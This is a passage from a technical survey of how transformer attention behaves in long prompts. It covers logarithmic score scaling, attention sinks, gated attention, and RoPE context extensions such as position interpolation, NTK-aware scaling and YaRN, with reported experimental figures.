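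Letting the model reason before answering helped less as the prompt grew. Bansal and colleagues explain this with a bound on attention. A generated token cannot receive a larger share of the buried information than its attention weight on that information. But the bound covers only a single attention step. If the model retrieves the right passage at one reasoning step and writes it out, later tokens can attend to the copy.

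### Multiplying scores by the logarithm of the length

If the required margin grows with ln *n*, an obvious remedy is to make the scores grow too. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Su, who argued in 2021 that a factor of log *n* keeps the entropy of attention steady across lengths, and to work by Chiang and Cholak in 2022. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by *s* ln *n*, where *s* is a constant. A relevant token with a margin of Δ before scaling then gets a weight of about

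$$a \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}.$$

With scaling, a token's share of the weight grows with context length if *s*Δ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At *s* = 0.43, the value from which Gollapudi and colleagues started training their scaled model, a token with a margin of 3.5 gets 94% of the weight at 200 tokens and 99.9% at a million. A token with a margin of 2 gets 32% and then 13%, a much smaller decline than without scaling. If a distractor has the higher score, scaling shifts weight towards the distractor.

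Nakanishi reports that models pretrained with this change learned faster and were better at retrieving key information from long contexts. Models that adopted it during or after pretraining got part of the benefit. YaRN, a method for stretching a model's position encoding, also rescales attention scores. Such changes affect comparisons of an attention head across prompt lengths, because they are designed so that the same query and key can produce a different score in a long prompt than in a short one.

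Theorists disagree about how fast the factor should grow. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives ln *n* for cases where the gaps between the top scores stay roughly constant. With a smaller factor, attention blends the tokens together, and with a larger one it leaves them almost unchanged. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) notes that theories based on normally distributed scores give the square root of ln *n*, and argues that the right rate depends on how densely keys cluster around the query. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) derives the rate from the number of scores within a given distance of the top one. The rate it calculates from real attention scores matches the one that works best in practice.

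In Gollapudi and colleagues' experiment, scaling raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, close to the dense retriever's, but did not stop dilution. The right document's highest score rose with length, but the competing scores rose more, and its weight still ended below 2%. On a harder retrieval test of about 1.7 million tokens, the scaled model answered only 1.3% of queries correctly. Discarding most of the documents before the later layers helped more, and combining this with scaling raised accuracy to 13.5%.

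A single scaling factor may also be wrong for a whole model. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads need different amounts of scaling, which makes sense if some heads pick out one token and others average many. Gollapudi and colleagues found such a difference in roles in layer 19. Besides the six heads that tracked the right document, another six acted as attention sinks and gave that document no more than an even share of attention at any length.

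## Attention sinks at short and long lengths

An attention sink is a token that receives a large attention weight but carries little content. It is usually the first token of the prompt, which in many models is only a marker for the beginning of the text. The six sink heads in Gollapudi and colleagues' retriever are not unusual. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 puts almost 80% of its attention on this marker in a typical prompt. Because the sink receives so much of the attention in short prompts, a change in it at long lengths would affect nearly every head.

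### Why spare weight goes to the first token

A head's attention weights have to sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, argue that heads learn to put the spare weight on the first token because every later token can attend to it. The token's content hardly matters. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to the line breaks.

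Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the sum-to-one explanation by training small models, of about 60 million parameters, with different kinds of attention. They count a head as having a sink if its weight on the first token, averaged over all positions in the input, exceeds 0.3. With softmax attention, 18% of heads had a sink. They then replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to one. By an equivalent measure, 0.4% of heads had a sink. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they summed to one again, 30% of heads had a sink. A billion-parameter sigmoid model without this division also had almost no sinks, and its loss was slightly higher than the softmax model's (3.10 against 3.07).

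In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, with its value fixed at zero. 73% of heads then had their sink on the extra key, and none had it on the first token. When Gu and colleagues instead fixed the value to a vector of length 20, fewer than 2% of heads had their sink on the extra key, and 26% had it on the first token. Training evidently favours a sink whose key matches almost any query and whose value adds almost nothing to the head's output.

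### How the first token becomes a sink

Gu and colleagues studied how the attention sink on the first token works in Llama 3 8B. Before scaling, an attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length, and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's key is much shorter than average, which on its own would lower its score, but the angle between this key and the other tokens' queries is small enough that the score is still high. The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so a head can give the token most of its attention weight and still write very little into the residual stream.

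The first token's key is unusual because its residual stream is unusual. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes information from other tokens into its vector. After the first few layers, a few of the vector's coordinates become very large, which researchers call massive activations. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector, which keeps those coordinates large and shrinks the rest. The resulting vector is very different from those at other positions, and the heads' key matrices can turn it into a key that most queries match.

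In a given model, the same first token has the same hidden state in a prompt of ten tokens as in a prompt of a million, because later tokens cannot affect it. Its value vector and its key before position encoding are also the same. This makes the attention sink an unusually good candidate for a mechanism that carries over from short prompts to long ones. Length can still affect the queries, the encoded distance back to the first token, and the number of other tokens among which attention is divided.

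Models differ, though, in whether the sink survives when every token is the same. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama and Mistral models a single token repeated many times, the sink disappeared. In those models, averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so every position looks like the first and has massive activations. GPT-2 XL kept a sink in 62% of its heads. GPT-2 models add a different learned vector at each position, so the first position remains distinguishable.

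In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the attention-sink circuit in the smallest GPT-2, using 40-token inputs. Tokens in the second half of the input gave the first position 56% of their attention, averaged over the heads in layers 4 to 11. Replacing the first position's learned vector with the second position's cut this to under 2%, while erasing the first token's own embedding made no difference. The circuit also relies on learned constants that GPT-2 adds to its queries, and removing them reduced the first position's share to 25%. Other models have sinks without such constants or without learned position vectors, so their sinks must form differently. Although most models have sinks, the GPT-2 circuit is therefore poor evidence of how they form in current long-context models.

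Attention sinks can also form without massive activations. Heads in Gu and colleagues' models with the extra key put a great deal of attention weight on that key, yet the models had no massive activations.

### Streaming millions of tokens through a short cache

Xiao and colleagues came across sinks while trying to run models on endless text. Keeping only the most recent keys and values in the cache saves memory, but it works only until the first tokens drop out. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B with a cache of the last 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 5,158 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Without the first tokens, the softmax redistributes a large share of each head's weight over ordinary text, and the heads' outputs no longer resemble those from training. Some models tolerated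 this much better, such as Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

The resulting method, StreamingLLM, kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens of books in four model families. At each step, the model could attend only to its cache, which held one or two thousand tokens in these experiments, although the result is sometimes mistaken for a 4-million-token context. StreamingLLM also numbers tokens by their position in the cache, so the model never has to represent a distance longer than the cache.

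Older information could in principle survive by being passed from token to token before it leaves the cache, but the retrieval results show no sign of this. Xiao and colleagues gave a Llama-2 model a stream of short lines with regular questions about earlier ones. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, it answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 back. A cache of 16,384 tokens moved the limit but didn't remove it, with accuracy of 28.5% at 13,800 tokens and zero at 18,400. Xiao and colleagues say that their method does not extend the context window. Their 4-million-token test shows that a sink remains useful over a very long stream, but the sink never shared attention with more than a few thousand other tokens at a time.

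The sink also appears in longer inputs. In Llama-2-7B, the token at position 4,096, the end of the model's trained length, often gave more than half its attention to the first token in every layer except the bottom two.

### A resting place and a brake on mixing

The simplest account of attention sinks is that they receive a head's attention when the head is idle. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. Retrieval heads also default to the first token when the model fails to recall a passage.

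Barbero and colleagues argue that resting heads serve a wider purpose. If a deep model blends too much information from different tokens, the vectors at different positions become hard to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token *i*'s starting vector affects token *j*'s vector after *L* layers, and they prove the bound

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\| \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i} .$$

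The sum covers every route from *i* to *j* through the positions in between. Each *ā* adds up the attention weights of all heads for one step of the route, plus a term for information that stays at the same position, and *C* limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If most heads put most of their weight on the first token, the products along routes between other tokens are small, and a change spreads less. Longer contexts and deeper models have more routes, so Barbero and colleagues expect them to need stronger sinks. The bound is an upper limit, and its derivation ignores how the change affects the attention weights, so it only suggests how real models might behave.

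To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the beginning marker. But removing the marker may break the model. In small models they had trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma fails in a similar way, the extra spreading could be a symptom of that failure and only weak evidence of what the sink normally does.

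This also matters when studying an excerpt from a long transcript. Models always trained with the marker first may need it there to work normally, so the excerpt should begin with it.

### Longer training makes sinks stronger, longer inputs make them weaker

Better evidence comes from Barbero and colleagues, who trained several models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. The models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks. Sinks became more common as the sequences grew, until the effect levelled off. All the models reached similar losses. Gu and colleagues similarly found that sinks did not form in models whose tokens could attend only to a short enough stretch of recent text.

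The larger Llama 3.1 models also have more sinks, as the over-mixing account predicts. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the marker is a sink for 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. Neither result distinguishes between the two accounts, because both results could have other explanations. A head that can attend to only 128 nearby tokens probably has relevant tokens to attend to more often, and so uses a sink less. A model with 16,128 heads may have more specialised heads that are of little use on any one prompt.

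Gu and colleagues also found that their sink measure tends to fall when the same model is given longer inputs. This need not contradict Barbero and colleagues, who compared different models trained at different lengths. Part of the fall occurs because the measure averages over all positions. The earliest tokens have few alternatives to the first one, and they make up a larger share of a short input. A head that spread its attention evenly would average 7% on the first token of a 64-token input, but only 0.4% at 2,048 tokens. For this reason, Gu and colleagues recommend comparing models at a fixed length, and mostly use 64 tokens.

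The rest of the fall is consistent with dilution, because a sink competes in the softmax like any other token. If all the other tokens score the same, the first token must outscore them by about 8.3 to take half the weight at 4,096 tokens. With that margin, it would keep only 0.4% at a million tokens. The rest would go to the text, and a head that did nothing in a short prompt would write an average of the whole prompt into the residual stream. How much harm this does depends on whether the value vectors cancel out.

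The two results are compatible because a longer input weakens the sink a model already has, while training on longer text teaches the model a stronger one. A model trained on very long sequences may have learned a margin large enough for its sink to keep half the attention weight at a million tokens. This is an extrapolation from small models, but it gives a reason to expect sinks to survive in models properly trained at that length, and to be less confident about models whose context windows were extended afterwards.

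Sliding-window attention, a common design, does change the sink abruptly with length. Each token in a sliding-window layer can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Gu and colleagues found that tokens close enough to attend to the first token used it as a sink. Later tokens could not, and the oldest token in their window typically did not become a sink in its place. Mistral-7B showed much the same pattern. So if a head in such a layer uses the first token as a sink in a short prompt, that finding does not hold for tokens beyond the window.

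### Gated attention, where heads can switch off without a sink

If idle heads use a sink because they cannot output nothing, giving them a way to do so should remove it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this by multiplying each head's output *o* by a gate,

$$o' = o \odot \sigma(xW),$$

where *x* is the normalised vector of the current token, *W* is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. Each coordinate of the gate lies between 0 and 1, so the model can shut a head off for one token and open it for the next.

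Among versions of a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, the ungated one put an average of 46.7% of its attention on the first token, and the gated one put 4.8%. Comparisons of several variants show which features of the gate matter.

| Model | Weight on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
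| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that ignores the current token | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gate that cannot close below one half | 45.1% | 892 |

The last variant is the most informative because it has the same form as the successful gate but cannot shut a head off. Nearly all of the sink remains, which is good evidence for the resting-place account, although a closed gate would also limit mixing. The gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left a large sink, so a large model can also have a large sink without most of its massive activations. Qiu and colleagues say the value gate does not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop of about a third.

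They then tested whether losing the sink helps with long inputs. They took models they had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, trained them further on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and then used YaRN to extend the context window to 128,000 tokens. The table gives scores on the RULER benchmark.

| Context length | No gate | Gate | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
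| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the position encoding was stretched, the gated and ungated models scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens, so the sink does not seem to hurt performance much within the trained length. Afterward, the ungated model lost more than half its score at 32,000 tokens and declined only a little more by 128,000. The change to the position encoding therefore did much more damage than the additional length. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sink depends on the original encoding and cannot adapt without further training. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation, and the gate has other effects that might have helped.

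In an ungated model, a head that puts most of its attention on the first token is probably inactive, because that token's value vector is so small. In a gated model, a head may spread its attention over the text while a closed gate blocks its output, so a researcher also has to check the gate to tell whether the head is active.

### How far up the measurements go

In their September 2026 preprint *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin state that nobody had measured sinks at a million tokens in the newest designs. Their main example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model with a million-token window that combines gated attention with a different kind of layer. They note that its technical report gives benchmark scores at that length but no sink measurements.

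Qiu and colleagues' figures for first-token weight under gated attention come from models trained on 4,096-token sequences. They reported only benchmark scores at 128,000 tokens, so the previous limit of 128,000 for gated attention is too generous. Xiao and colleagues' direct measurement was also at 4,096 tokens. The sink heads in Gollapudi and colleagues' retriever still did not attend to the right document at 948,000 tokens, but this doesn't establish that they kept their weight on the sink.

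The preprint's own experiments provide little evidence about long contexts. Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about one million parameters on 96-token sequences and tested them on up to 768 tokens. In the ordinary softmax model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768. That share rose from about 30 times an even share to 97 times, which they interpret as the sink getting worse with length. But the share would also fall and the ratio rise if the first token's attention score before the softmax exceeded the others by a fixed margin, so the head's preference may not have changed.

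Their test of gating was inconclusive, as they acknowledge. Three training runs of the same ungated model gave sinks of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, a range far wider than the difference the gate made. The gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model. Changing the training objective gave a clearer result. When the model had to predict only the final answer instead of every token, its sink shrank to 4.9% and its retrieval accuracy stayed about the same. That fits the idea that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read.

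The more useful part of the preprint is its plan to test Kimi K3 at seven lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues would count the sink as fixed if the first token's average attention weight stays below 5% at every length, and as not fixed if it exceeds 20% at any. They had not yet run the test. They also plan to run an ungated softmax model with a long window for comparison, which would show whether an ordinary sink keeps its weight among a million tokens.

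## Rotary position encoding and what stretching it does to attention heads

Stretching the position encoding made Qiu and colleagues' ungated model perform worse without changing its weights, so its heads must have computed different attention scores. Developers commonly change the position encoding to lengthen a context window, so a head studied in the original model may behave differently in the extended model people use.

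### An attention score as a sum of rotating parts

The attention formula compares a query with a key but contains nothing about where the two tokens are. Many open models add this information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position *p*, it rotates pair *n* by an angle of *p*ω<sub>n</sub>, where

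$$\omega_n = B^{-n/h}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, h-1 .$$

Here *h* is the number of pairs and *B* is a constant called the base. When a head compares a query with a key *m* tokens earlier, the two rotations cancel except for the difference in position. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score as

$$S(m) = \mathrm{Re} \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} z_n\, e^{\,i m \omega_n}, \qquad z_n = \frac{Q_n \overline{K_n}}{\sqrt{d}},$$

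where the complex numbers *Q*<sub>n</sub> and *K*<sub>n</sub> stand for pair *n* of the query and the key before rotation. The content of the two tokens determines *z*<sub>n</sub>, which gives each part of the sum a size and a starting angle. The distance between the tokens then turns each part at its own speed.

The speeds differ enormously. With 64 pairs and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3, they work out as follows.

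| Pair | Rotation per token | Turns in 32,768 tokens | Turns in a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1 radian (57 degrees) | 5,215 | 159,000 |
| Slowest | 0.0000025 radians | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Fast and slow pairs therefore tend to suit different kinds of heads. Moving a key by one token changes the fastest pair's contribution a great deal, so a previous-token head needs the fast pairs. But a fast pair repeats itself. After 710 tokens, the fastest one has made 113 turns and is within 0.0001 radians of where it started, so a head has to combine pairs of different speeds to single out one distance. The slow pairs barely rotate over thousands of tokens, so their contributions depend almost entirely on content, which suits a head that attends to a name wherever it occurs.

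Wu and colleagues found an extreme case of reliance on a slow pair in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model. They compared each query's scores for two different keys in this layer and added up the squared sizes of the coefficients behind the differences. A single pair, the 52nd fastest of 64, accounted for 92% of the total. Over 32,768 tokens it turns by only 0.54 radians, less than a tenth of a circle, so a ranking of keys that depends on it is stable at that length. At the same speed, it would make half a turn by a distance of about 190,000 tokens, which would reverse the sign of its contribution, and 2.6 turns in a million tokens. An attention head could therefore score the right key higher throughout a short-prompt study and the wrong one higher far into a long prompt, with no change in its weights.

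### Distance preferences and unseen angles

A head's preference for a fixed distance is more likely to carry over to long prompts, because the formula for the attention score has no term for prompt length. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* concludes that the distance a head scores highest stays the same at every length, unless a longer prompt makes available a distance that scores even higher. In the paper's experiments, accuracy with RoPE still fell from 100% to 83% as the sequences grew from 12 to 48 tokens and attention became more diluted. A model with a learned vector for each absolute position was perfect within its trained range but scored about 7% beyond it, where chance was 5%. GPT-2 small, the source of the indirect-object circuit, uses learned positions of this kind, so its circuits are less likely to transfer to longer prompts than circuits from models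 with RoPE.

Models with RoPE fail beyond their trained length, which is surprising if the score depends only on content and distance. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) traces the failure to the slow pairs. A fast pair goes through every angle many times during training, so a longer prompt produces no new ones, but a pair that never completes a turn during training reaches new angles as soon as the prompt exceeds the trained length. In the example with a base of 500,000, a full turn takes more than 32,768 tokens for 22 of the 64 pairs. A model trained at that length and given a million tokens would have to use all 22 at angles that never occurred in training.

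Peng and colleagues add that a slow pair gives every distance within the trained length its own angle. A token's distance from the first token is its absolute position, so the network can learn to use absolute position even though RoPE's formula encodes only relative distance.

Inputs beyond the trained length probably disrupt attention sinks. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a head's queries and keys form tight, separate clusters, that this arrangement makes sinks possible, and that such inputs damage it. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that the first token's key gets a high score because of its angle to the queries. Extra rotation could change that angle and weaken the sink.

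Rounding errors also grow with position. In 32-bit floating point, numbers just under a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding can shift an angle of that size by up to 0.03 radians, which is small compared with the one radian per token that the fastest pair rotates. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, numbers of that size are 4,096 apart. Software that computed positions in bfloat16 would give thousands of neighbouring tokens the same rotation, and a previous-token head would fail for reasons unrelated to what it had learned. Researchers who recompute attention weights for a long prompt need to use the model's own precision, or they may mistake a rounding error for a change in the head.

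### Three ways to stretch the rotations

A RoPE extension slows the rotation of some or all of the pairs so that a longer prompt stays within the range of angles covered in training. Peng and colleagues call the ratio of the new length to the old one the scale factor, *s*. For example, if a model with 64 pairs and a base of 10,000 was trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, extending it to 65,536 tokens gives *s* = 16.

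**Position interpolation** divides every position by *s*. With *s* = 16, token 65,536 gets the rotation that token 4,096 originally had, and the rotation between any two tokens stays within the trained range. But nearby positions become harder to tell apart, because for fixed content the new score at a distance of 16 equals the old score at a distance of 1. A previous-token head whose score peaked one token back would now peak 16 tokens back, until further training corrected it. Peng and colleagues report that even with further training, earlier models extended this way could reach a scale factor of only about 8 before their output deteriorated.

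**NTK-aware scaling**, which a user called bloc97 posted on Reddit in 2023, changes the base instead of the positions. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn that predicts trouble with fine detail when the inputs contain no high frequencies. The new base is

$$B' = B \cdot s^{\,h/(h-1)},$$

or about 167,000 in the example. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest becomes exactly 16 times slower, and the rest fall in between. Some slow pairs don't slow down enough. The pair with *n* = 46 does not quite complete a turn in 4,096 tokens, and the new base makes it 7.6 times slower. At 65,536 tokens, it reaches the angle it would once have reached at about 8,700, twice its trained range. Developers therefore have to choose a larger base than the formula gives, usually by trial and error.

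**YaRN** counts how many turns each pair makes within the original trained length and treats the pairs accordingly. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend thresholds of 1 and 32 turns:

1. The 21 fastest pairs, with *n* from 0 to 20, make more than 32 turns in 4,096 tokens. YaRN leaves them alone.
2. The 18 slowest, with *n* from 46 to 63, make less than one turn. YaRN makes them 16 times slower, as position interpolation would.
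3. For the 25 pairs in between, YaRN blends the original speed with the slowed one. A pair that makes *r* turns keeps a share (*r* − 1)/31 of its original speed and takes the rest from the slowed version. The pair with *n* = 32 makes 6.5 turns, so its share is 0.18 and its new speed is 0.18 + 0.82/16 = 0.23 of the old one.

The table shows how many times slower each method makes five of the pairs.

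| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 0 | 652 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| *n* = 20 | 37 | 16 | 2.4 | 1 |
| *n* = 32 | 6.5 | 16 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| *n* = 46 | 0.87 | 16 | 7.6 | 16 |
| *n* = 63 | 0.08 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

YaRN also sharpens attention by multiplying every query and every key by 0.1 ln(*s*) + 1, a formula Peng and colleagues fitted to the lowest perplexity they could get from several Llama models. At a scale factor *s* of 16, each vector is multiplied by 1.28, so the attention score, which is proportional to their dot product, is multiplied by 1.63.

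The multiplier can have a large effect on an individual head. Suppose the relevant token outscores each of 65,535 equal distractors by 8. Without the multiplier, that token gets 4% of the attention weight. The multiplier increases the margin to about 13 and the token's weight to 88%. On a 200-token prompt, the same multiplier raises the weight from 94% to almost 100%. It could also make a head that used to blend several tokens pick out just one.

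Peng and colleagues' results support the explanation based on unseen angles. They extended Llama 2 7B's context window 16-fold and trained the model further on segments of 64,000 tokens. Its perplexity was 2.42 at 65,536 tokens but above 10 at 131,072. They then doubled the scale factor and trained for 200 more steps on segments of the same length. Perplexity at 131,072 tokens fell to 2.37, even though the model had never trained on anything that long. Most of the earlier failure must have come from the rotations, since the number of competing tokens was the same in both tests at 131,072 tokens.

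Slower rotation still makes nearby distances harder to tell apart. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, a 2026 workshop paper, slowing the rotation works when the relations in long text resemble stretched versions of those in short text, as they approximately do in natural language. It can fail when the distance between related tokens does not grow with the text. A reference to an earlier topic may be ten times as far back in a document ten times as long, but the previous token is always one token back. Position interpolation is therefore more likely than YaRN to disrupt the first half of the induction mechanism, which attends to the previous token.

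Developers can also set a different base before training. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka et al., 2026) finds that a larger base improves interpolation but worsens extrapolation. Setting the base to the training length improved extrapolation. Two models with the same window can therefore depend on different pairs, so a finding about which pairs a head uses in one model may not hold for the other.

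### Whether a short prompt runs with the extension on

A short-prompt finding may describe a setting that the model never uses on long prompts. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to run an extension. The software can keep the scale factor fixed, so that even a ten-token prompt runs with stretched rotations. Or it can use dynamic scaling, which computes the factor from the current length *l* and the original trained length *L*:

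$$s = \max\left(1,\ \frac{l}{L}\right).$$

With dynamic scaling, the example model keeps its original rotations on any prompt up to 4,096 tokens. Its slowest pairs rotate at half their original speed at 8,192 tokens and at a sixteenth of it at 65,536 tokens. Every short-prompt study of this model would therefore describe heads with the original rotations, even if the researchers used the same software that people use for long prompts. With a fixed factor, a short-prompt study of the extended model would use the same rotations that the model uses on long prompts, but an older study of the original model would not.

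Both methods were in use by 2023. Peng and colleagues report that Qwen 7B adjusts its base dynamically, while Code Llama uses a fixed base of one million. They recommend dynamic scaling because a fixed factor can reduce performance on prompts shorter than the original trained length and fails abruptly beyond the extended length. Outsiders cannot check which method today's closed models use, or whether they use RoPE at all.

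Dynamic scaling also complicates experiments. Changing the scaling factor changes the rotation of every earlier token, so the cache should store keys before rotation. If a researcher copies a rotated key from a short run into a long one, the two runs may use different scaling factors, and that mismatch alone might stop the head from attending to the key. Copying the residual stream avoids this because the model then computes the key and applies the current rotation.

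Stretching can considerably lower a model's scores on short prompts. Peng and colleagues extended the context window of the first Llama 7B model 16-fold by several methods, with 400 steps of further training for each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the original model scored 35.7, compared with 25.9 after position interpolation, 27.7 after the NTK-aware method, and 30.0 after YaRN. YaRN's blended rotations without its attention-score multiplier did better, at 32.7, although full YaRN was slightly ahead on two of the other three benchmarks. Llama 2 7B lost much less, falling from 43.8 to 42.5 with YaRN. A circuit found before the extension still needs retesting afterwards, which can be done with short prompts.

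### Familiar attention patterns, missed needles

*Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how the extensions affect attention weights in Llama 2 7B and two similar models, all now several generations old. Without an extension, the attention pattern became erratic on 8,000-token sequences, twice Llama 2's trained length. Position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN each restored a pattern like the one at 2,000 tokens.

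They also measured the difference between average attention distributions, with lower figures meaning more similar distributions. At 2,048 tokens, YaRN and NTK-aware scaling left Llama 2's average distribution almost unchanged, with differences of 0.05 and 0.06, compared with 1.29 for position interpolation. At 8,192 tokens, they used Llama 3 as the reference because it had been trained on longer sequences. NTK-aware scaling came closest to it at 1.68, followed by YaRN at 1.72, position interpolation at 2.29 and unmodified Llama 2 at 2.57.

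This is encouraging for findings about typical attention but is much weaker evidence about individual heads, because the figures average attention over heads, layers and examples. Attention sinks take a large share of the weight in most models, so an extension that restored them would bring the average back to normal even if a few retrieval heads had stopped working.

The needle tests suggest that something like this can happen. The extended models passed more tests than the original, but they failed more often as prompts grew longer, until they failed almost every test. The failures clustered where attention had high entropy, meaning that the model spread its attention weight over many tokens. Dilution raises entropy in longer prompts anyway, so a correlation across lengths is weak evidence that entropy and failure are linked. But Zhong and colleagues saw the same association among needles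 at different depths in prompts of the same length. Even this does not show that high entropy causes failure, because a model may spread its attention as a result of failing to find the needle.

They got better evidence by training two models with NTK-aware scaling on the same number of tokens, one in 4,000-token sequences and the other in 32,000-token sequences. The model trained on longer sequences had much lower entropy at 64,000 tokens and passed many more needle tests, while training on the shorter ones barely changed the entropy. Training on longer sequences may have improved many things besides attention, but it clearly provided something that changing the rotation had not.

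Perplexity, the usual measure of whether an extension works, can also make a failed extension look successful, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model with an unsuitable base could keep a low perplexity on long text but be unable to retrieve information from it. The paper concludes that unseen angles are only part of the problem. It derives a further effect of RoPE, that a head's extra attention to similar tokens over random ones declines with distance, and argues that each context length requires a minimum base.

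Training at the target length may not remove a model's sensitivity to position either. *Shuffle the Context* reports that after standard long-context training, accuracy still depended strongly on where the relevant evidence was, even when the task's format and difficulty were held constant. The paper proposes changing the position numbers of parts of a training text and training the model to give consistent predictions. If this works as intended, the model should rely more on content and less on particular rotation angles.

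### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Two papers from 2026 argue that RoPE has limits no choice of base can remove. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris et al., 2026) proves that as the context grows, the probability that a head favours a much more distant position over a nearer one approaches one half. So does the probability that a key that outscores another at one position will score lower than it at a different position. A larger base helps a head tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart.

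Wu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, define a pair of related failures more precisely. For one query and two keys, let the lead of the better key be

$$D(m) = S_+(m) - S_-(m), \qquad D(0) > 0 .$$

Both keys are at the same distance *m*, and their content stays fixed. *Semantic reversal* occurs wherever *D*(*m*) is negative. In the paper's example, the query comes from "country" and the keys from "France" and "chair". The head scores "France" higher at distance zero but "chair" higher at some other distance. The reversal probability is the share of distances in the window at which *D*(*m*) is negative.

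*Positional insensitivity* concerns a single key that moves by one token. The head is insensitive at distance *m* if

$$\frac{|S(m+1) - S(m)|}{\sqrt{\sum_n |z_n|^2}} < \zeta ,$$

where ζ is a chosen threshold. Dividing by the overall size of the coefficients makes heads with large and small scores comparable.

The two requirements conflict because the fast pairs that make the score respond to a one-token shift also behave like random noise over a long window. Wu and colleagues prove that if the coefficients of the fast pairs have a combined size of *U*, calculated like the square root above, their total contribution averages close to zero and has a standard deviation of about *U*/√2.

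Suppose the slow pairs give "France" a constant lead of 2 and the fast pairs have a combined size of 2. If the noise from the fast pairs follows a normal distribution, the total lead is negative at about 8% of distances. If the fast pairs have twice that size, it is negative at 24%. In a long enough window, the slow pairs also complete many turns, so their average contribution falls towards zero too, and the probability of a negative lead approaches one half.

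The main theorem combines these effects to show that, for a given lead, threshold ζ and tolerated share of reversals, at least one requirement fails beyond some context length. The bound relies on the approximation that the total noise stays close to a normal distribution, and it doesn't guarantee that either requirement is met below that length.

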